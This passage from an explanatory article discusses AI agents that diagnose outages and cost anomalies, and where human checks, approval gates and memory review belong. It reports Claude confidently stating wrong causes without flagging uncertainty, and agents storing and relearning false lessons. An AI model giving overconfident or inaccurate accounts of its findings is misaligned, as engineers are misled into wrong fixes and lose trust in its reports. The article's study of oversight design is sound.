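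There is still a good argument for sending reports directly to the owner, who is often the quickest person to refute a wrong explanation. A central cost team that checks everything first can also become a bottleneck, and AWS promotes the agent as a way to bring cost expertise to every engineer. The risk is much lower if the message is phrased as a question and doesn't assign blame. For example, the booking team could receive this message: "Server hours rose by 10,000 last week. Tuesday's deployment may explain up to $1,000 of the $3,000 increase. Did you expect this?" It names a change and an amount but no person, and it makes clear that the other $2,000 is unexplained. Customers can upload standing instructions for the agent, which could include this format.

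For an anomaly of this size, the decision rule from the outage example favours checking the agent's explanation before sending the ticket. A wrong ticket could easily waste several hours of engineers' time, while waiting an hour adds $18 to the bill.

### No published accuracy figure

The FinOps Agent was apparently still in preview in early December 2026. AWS's product page labels it a preview, and the user guide lists no release after the preview of 9 June. Control Cloud counted four billing announcements at re:Invent, none about the agent. AWS is still working on it, though. IAMTrail's *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026) records a new set of permissions for the agent on 20 November.

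AWS's guides don't state how often its cost investigations find the right cause. The guide to the Amazon Q version says that when the investigation can't identify a definite cause, it "does not fabricate an explanation", but this describes intended behavior rather than a measured result. The FinOps Agent's guide warns that the root cause "might not always be correct" and tells customers to treat it as a starting point. Both products use the same method, so the warning applies to both.

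A search in early December 2026 found no published figure for how often any cost agent names the right cause of an anomaly. In *FinOps Agent*, Vo, Kesarwani and colleagues (2025) tested an agent built at IBM and concluded that it could plan and carry out tasks as well as a human practitioner. But they tested it on only one task, reviewing possible savings to make room in a budget for a new product, which is different from explaining why a bill rose.

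A team that wants such a figure has to produce its own. It needs to save the cost data for individual resources within 14 days of an anomaly, or it can no longer replay the anomaly with the same data. It should also grade the answers in dollars, so that a partly correct answer gets credit for the share of the cost it explains. In the example with the expired discount, naming the deployment would earn credit for at most $1,000 of the $3,000.

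## Where checks belong between the alert and the post-incident review

An error in an investigation does little damage until someone relies on it. A search that timed out is harmless while it sits in the agent's record, but not once the agent cites it as proof that nothing changed. The error then gets more expensive when responders read the conclusion, change a live system because of it and close the incident, and when the agent saves it as a lesson. A team can place a check before each of these points, and another straight after the change:

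| Point in the incident | Who or what checks | What they see | If the check fails or time runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before a query result counts as evidence | The program that runs the agent's queries | Whether the query worked, and which system and period it covered | The result stays on record but supports nothing, and the report lists the gap |
| Before the agent posts a finding | A review agent, and queries that engineers wrote in advance | The claim, its evidence and the explanations still open | The agent posts a partial finding with a list of what is missing |
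| Before anyone changes the system | The on-call engineer | The exact action, its predicted effect and the way to undo it | A risky change waits for a second person, while a cheap, reversible one can go ahead |
| After the change | A fixed query, and someone who works on the affected service | The symptom and an early sign of the fault, for a period set in advance | The team reopens the diagnosis |
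| Before the incident closes | The engineer who led the response | What ended the harm, and what confirms the cause | The incident closes with its cause marked "suspected" or "unknown" |
| Before the agent stores a lesson | The owner of the service | The reviewed cause, its evidence and a test of the lesson on past incidents | The lesson stays out of the agent's instructions |

### Three teams' arrangements

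Diviner only advises and leaves mitigation to responders. The owners of each service approve changes to its diagnostic instructions.

The Kiro team's agent investigates with read-only access to AWS accounts. In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step on the ticket, with each claim linked to its query. The on-call engineer read it and typed one sentence to decide what to do. Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but the diagnosis named two possible causes, a production bug and capacity scaling, so the engineer still had a real choice to make.

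Anthropic's *Claude on call* is an account by Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on the team that runs the company's system for building and testing code. Claude posts its first analysis in a chat channel, where engineers can add a hypothesis or redirect the investigation while it runs.

| | Diviner | Kiro team's agent | Claude in Anthropic's build-system team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First result | Useful hypothesis after a median of 7.0 minutes | Diagnosis after 13 minutes 35 seconds in one example | First analysis after a median of 14 minutes |
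| Changes to live systems | None | None to AWS accounts | Claude proposes code changes, and a separate agent adjusts feature flags during releases |
| Who decides on a fix | Responders | The on-call engineer | The on-call engineer, who reviews and deploys the proposed code |
| Stored lessons | Replay tests and owner approval for instructions | Corrections go into every later session, and people review new playbooks | Claude adds to a log automatically, and the team turns repeated patterns into instructions |

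The times aren't comparable because Diviner's covers only useful hypotheses, while Anthropic's covers every first analysis, right or wrong. The Kiro and Anthropic accounts come from companies describing their own products, and Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude's analyses are correct. These accounts are better evidence of how the teams work than of how accurate their agents are.

### Before a finding reaches anyone

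The first check happens automatically. Before Diviner runs a query, the program around the model checks that the agent has permission and hasn't used up its budget, and sets a deadline. If a data source is down, the program withdraws only the tools that depend on it, so the agent can continue with the rest. The responder has to know when this happens. If the ticket seller's flag history had been unavailable on that Tuesday, an agent could have investigated everything else methodically and missed the actual cause.

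The check before posting needs a time limit. Diviner limits how many times its review agent can send back unsupported claims, because the agent could otherwise keep asking for more evidence while the outage continued. Ghosh and colleagues report that a typical investigation takes about 15 minutes, but one in twenty takes more than 24 minutes. Responders can look at an investigation's saved progress before it finishes.

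The ticket seller could have required its agent to post its partial findings ten minutes after the page. The post at 10:02 might have read: "Open connections began to climb at 09:41. The 09:10 deployment doesn't explain the delay. I haven't checked the flag history yet." The engineer would have read this three minutes before she started the rollback.

Posting a finding can also create work for other teams. Several of Kiro's agents may investigate alarms from the same incident, and each might ask another team for help. The agents share a record of these requests, so ten of them file only one ticket. That ticket can still be wrong, so a person may need to approve it before it is filed, as with the tickets that AWS's FinOps agent creates from a chat.

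Once people can see the finding, they can add what the telemetry lacks, as the ticket seller's colleague did when he remembered the seat map. It's better to let the agent post its first analysis before anyone suggests a cause. If an engineer has already blamed the deployment, the agent's agreement is no longer independent.

### Before and after the change

At Google, an agent that wants to change a live system must go through a separate control program. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the program does a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident and looks for other actions in progress. Agents may mitigate minor incidents alone, but critical operations need an engineer's approval. If the program finds a higher risk than usual, it sends even a normally automatic action to an engineer. Engineers can also pause all agents' actions at once.

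Looking for other actions prevents collisions. It also keeps responders from undoing two suspected changes at once, which would hide which one had helped.

A request for approval can go unanswered, especially at night. For a risky action, the team should treat silence as a refusal and page a second person. The team can decide in advance which minor, reversible actions may go ahead without an answer.

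Malhotra gives an example of checking after a change. At ten one evening, a colleague told him that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. It reported that turning the flag off would be safe, and Malhotra asked his colleague to do it. Three minutes later, Claude confirmed that the rules for skipping the tests were gone and the error rate was back to normal.

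A responder needs both observations, because the first showed that the change had taken effect and the second showed that the harm had stopped. If the error rate recovers while the rules are still in place, something else ended the errors. If the errors continue after the rules are gone, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete.

Three minutes was probably long enough for that fault, because a skipping rule either applies or doesn't, but it would have been too short for the ticket seller's leak. Google's agent waits for a set period after a mitigation, then finishes if the alert has cleared or starts a new investigation if it hasn't. It could finish too early if the fault takes longer than that period to produce symptoms again, so the team should match the wait to the suspected fault.

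Where the team looks for recovery also matters. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes a production incident in which the investigation blamed a fault that closed database connections. Thirty minutes later, an engineer responsible for a downstream service reported that fixing the database hadn't solved the problem. Checking that service as soon as the database was fixed might have revealed this sooner.

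The agent that made the diagnosis can run this check fairly safely if someone has already chosen the measurement, the limit and the waiting time, because it only has to compare numbers, not judge its own reasoning. If the numbers don't recover, the failed prediction is new evidence for the next round. When Google's agent can't find a cause, it passes its whole investigation history to an engineer so that she doesn't have to start over.

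### Before the incident closes

The cause of an incident may still be uncertain after service recovers. The team should record recovery and the status of the diagnosis separately, because a single "resolved" label can make a successful mitigation look like a confirmed diagnosis.

When an on-call engineer at Google declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a list of the exact actions that responders took. She accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion while she still remembers the details, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues use the answers to evaluate their agents. But the list doesn't record why the system failed.

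Palcuie, on another team at Anthropic, has Claude draft post-incident reviews from chat messages and meeting transcripts. He finds the drafts readable but weak on causes, because Claude settles on a cause too quickly and doesn't know history that nobody wrote down. His team therefore tells Claude to insert a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure, and people must resolve every to-do before a review becomes official.

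This works only if Claude recognises when it is uncertain, which Palcuie says it does imperfectly. When Claude repeatedly mistook a lost cache for rising demand, it stated the wrong cause confidently, so it might not have added a to-do there. Reviewers therefore need to check the confident passages too.

If nobody has time to establish the cause, the team can close the incident with the cause marked "suspected" so that later searches can exclude it. Without that mark, a confident guess would look just like a confirmed cause.

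### How a wrong conclusion spreads

Suppose fewer of the ticket seller's customers had opened the seat map after the rollback, and the connection pool had not filled up again until the next morning. The engineers would have closed the incident on Tuesday, and their agent might have stored this lesson: "Connection pool full after a deployment. Roll back."

On Wednesday, the agent reads the lesson before it begins. It finds another recent deployment and recommends another rollback. The rollback restarts the booking service, which empties the pool, and purchases work again. The agent records a second success. After a third, the lesson looks like a well-tested pattern, although every entry depends on the same mistake.

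*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this loop in agents that do other kinds of work. An agent that copies a faulty record can produce another faulty record, which then misleads it on later tasks. People who inspect the records still miss some of the faulty ones.

Deleting the original lesson may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that the agent can relearn the same error from its remaining records of what it did while following the lesson. At the ticket seller, someone could delete Tuesday's lesson but leave Wednesday's rollback on file as an apparent success. Their direct evidence for this effect is a correlation between older and newer rules.

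In seven of nine comparisons on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, agents that kept only records of past runs did better than agents that kept only rules inferred from those runs. The best design overall kept the records, wrote new guidance when a task needed it and discarded the guidance afterwards.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, estimated how often stored lessons do harm. They collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory, and had a language model compare the failed and successful runs. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of all failures and didn't apply to the task in another 12%. In the rest of the 52%, the agent had misused a valid item or overlooked a better one.

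Memory also helped the agent solve tasks it would otherwise have failed. Its average score was 79.5 without memory and 87.0 with the lessons that Lee and colleagues extracted from past runs. The score rose to 90.2 when each lesson also linked to the run it came from, which the agent could open to check the lesson.

In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), an agent turned each resolved incident into new diagnostic playbooks and fault detectors. As this memory grew, the agent resolved incidents faster and more cheaply.

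None of the three studies of faulty memories involved outages. Lee and colleagues' agent at least had reliable information about whether each past run had succeeded. An incident agent may lack this, because a restart can make a wrong diagnosis look correct. Wrong lessons may therefore be harder to avoid in incident response.

### Controlling what an agent remembers

The Kiro team's agent receives stored corrections at the start of every session, and bad material has already got into them. Somarouthu reports that the process for capturing corrections once accepted "whatever text was pending at session end". When a session was interrupted, raw ticket comments could be saved as corrections, and the agent treated them as operational knowledge in later sessions. The team now checks each entry's structure before saving it and prunes the collection every night. Somarouthu concludes that without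 such curation, a process accumulates bad information as efficiently as knowledge.

A structure check catches a stray comment but would pass the ticket seller's false lesson, which is well formed. People on the Kiro team review new playbooks, and their review should catch some false lessons. The agent also edits documentation that has misled it, so a wrong edit could mislead engineers as well as the agent in later sessions.

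Anthropic's build-system team lets Claude write to its log automatically. Each entry records what happened, the cause, the fix and anything worth remembering, and Claude reads the log at the start of every investigation. When a pattern appears often enough, the team moves it into Claude's standing instructions. Anthropic doesn't mention any review of new entries before Claude uses them.

The advantage is speed, since a lesson from Tuesday is available on Wednesday. The risk is that a repeated diagnosis counts as confirmation, even though Claude read the earlier entries before making it. In the ticket seller's case, three mistaken rollbacks could become a standing instruction. Palcuie's team, at the same company, is more cautious. He warns that circulating unreviewed documents causes "a loss of truth".

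A lesson about how to investigate is less risky than one that prescribes a fix, because it can remain useful when the cause is different, whereas "roll back when the pool is full" can lead the next investigation to the wrong answer. Malhotra's favourite entry tells the agent to look at the data before forming a theory. Claude wrote it after Malhotra had drawn a conclusion from a configuration file without checking the metrics.

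Diviner has different rules for history and instructions. Software summarises past incidents automatically, but only after responders have reviewed them. Instructions have more influence, because they determine which checks the agent runs, so a change to them has to pass several steps:

1. Software groups recurring failures and proposes the smallest change that might correct them.
2. The old and new versions investigate the same past incidents with the same saved data. The new one must do better on the cases it was meant to fix without getting materially worse on other relevant cases.
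3. The owner of the instructions sees the changed text, the reasons for it, the replay results and any cases that got worse, then approves, revises or rejects it.
4. An approved change gets a new version number, and the team can return to the old version.

Ghosh and colleagues report about 30 proposed new skills, which are instructions for single diagnostic checks. Owners accepted 90% of the proposals that reached them, which could mean that the replay tests had removed most of the bad ones or that the owners approved too readily. Updated skills scored 20% to 40% higher, but this is a before-and-after comparison based on few incidents.

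Diviner also records which version of each instruction an investigation used. If an instruction turns out to be wrong, the team can use those records to find the diagnoses it may have affected. That would help with mistakes that remain after someone deletes the lesson.

A small team could combine the automatic log with Diviner's approval step. The agent would save a lesson immediately, mark it as unconfirmed and link it to the original queries. Like past incidents in Diviner, the lesson could suggest what to check but not serve as evidence. It would become an instruction only after the service's owner approved it. When counting repetitions, the owner would include only those whose causes reviewers had confirmed separately.

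### Whether the checks cost the agent its speed

Of the six checks, the ones before the finding and before the change add most of the delay before the first mitigation. Companies use these agents because they are fast, and that delay could remove the advantage. A program can check a query result almost instantly. Three of the other checks take place after the change, when the harm has usually stopped. If it hasn't, responders learn from the recovery check that they need to keep working.

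Much of that work can run in parallel. Suppose an agent needs 15 minutes to investigate, and a second model needs 12 to investigate separately from the same alert. An engineer spends three minutes looking at the raw data and three reading the report, and a dry run takes one minute. Done one after another, these steps take:

15 + 12 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 34 minutes

If the second model and the engineer's first look overlap with the agent's investigation, and the dry run with her reading, the total is:

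15 + 3 = 18 minutes

The checks then add three minutes instead of 19. At the $5,000 a minute that the online grocer lost, the 16 minutes saved are worth $80,000.

Google already runs many checks at once. Its investigation dashboards use more than a hundred automated troubleshooting tools, which product teams built for their own services. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards reduced mean mitigation time by roughly 44% in the incidents they support. They don't explain how they made that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their A/B test of AI-generated hypotheses, but it suggests that extra checks don't have to slow responders down.

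An earlier start can also make up for the time that checks take. At Meta, investigations triggered by early alerts delivered their results before those triggered by the incident in 95% of matched cases. The ticket seller's agent could have started when half the database connections were in use. If the number climbed steadily from 09:41 to 09:50, it would have reached half at about 09:46, six minutes before the page. Early alerts produce more false alarms, so Meta limits how much work these alerts can trigger. Early alerts don't help when a system fails without warning.

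The remaining delay should depend on how risky the action is, as in the grocer's choice between a rollback and a database restore. A team can also let a responder who recognises a failure apply a practised, reversible fix without waiting for the agent.

Software can run ten checks at once, but an engineer woken at 2:33 in the morning can't read ten reports at once. If she has to approve every query and finding, she will probably start approving them without reading. The team should leave routine comparisons to software and save her time for decisions that need her judgement, such as choosing between the two causes in the Kiro agent's diagnosis.
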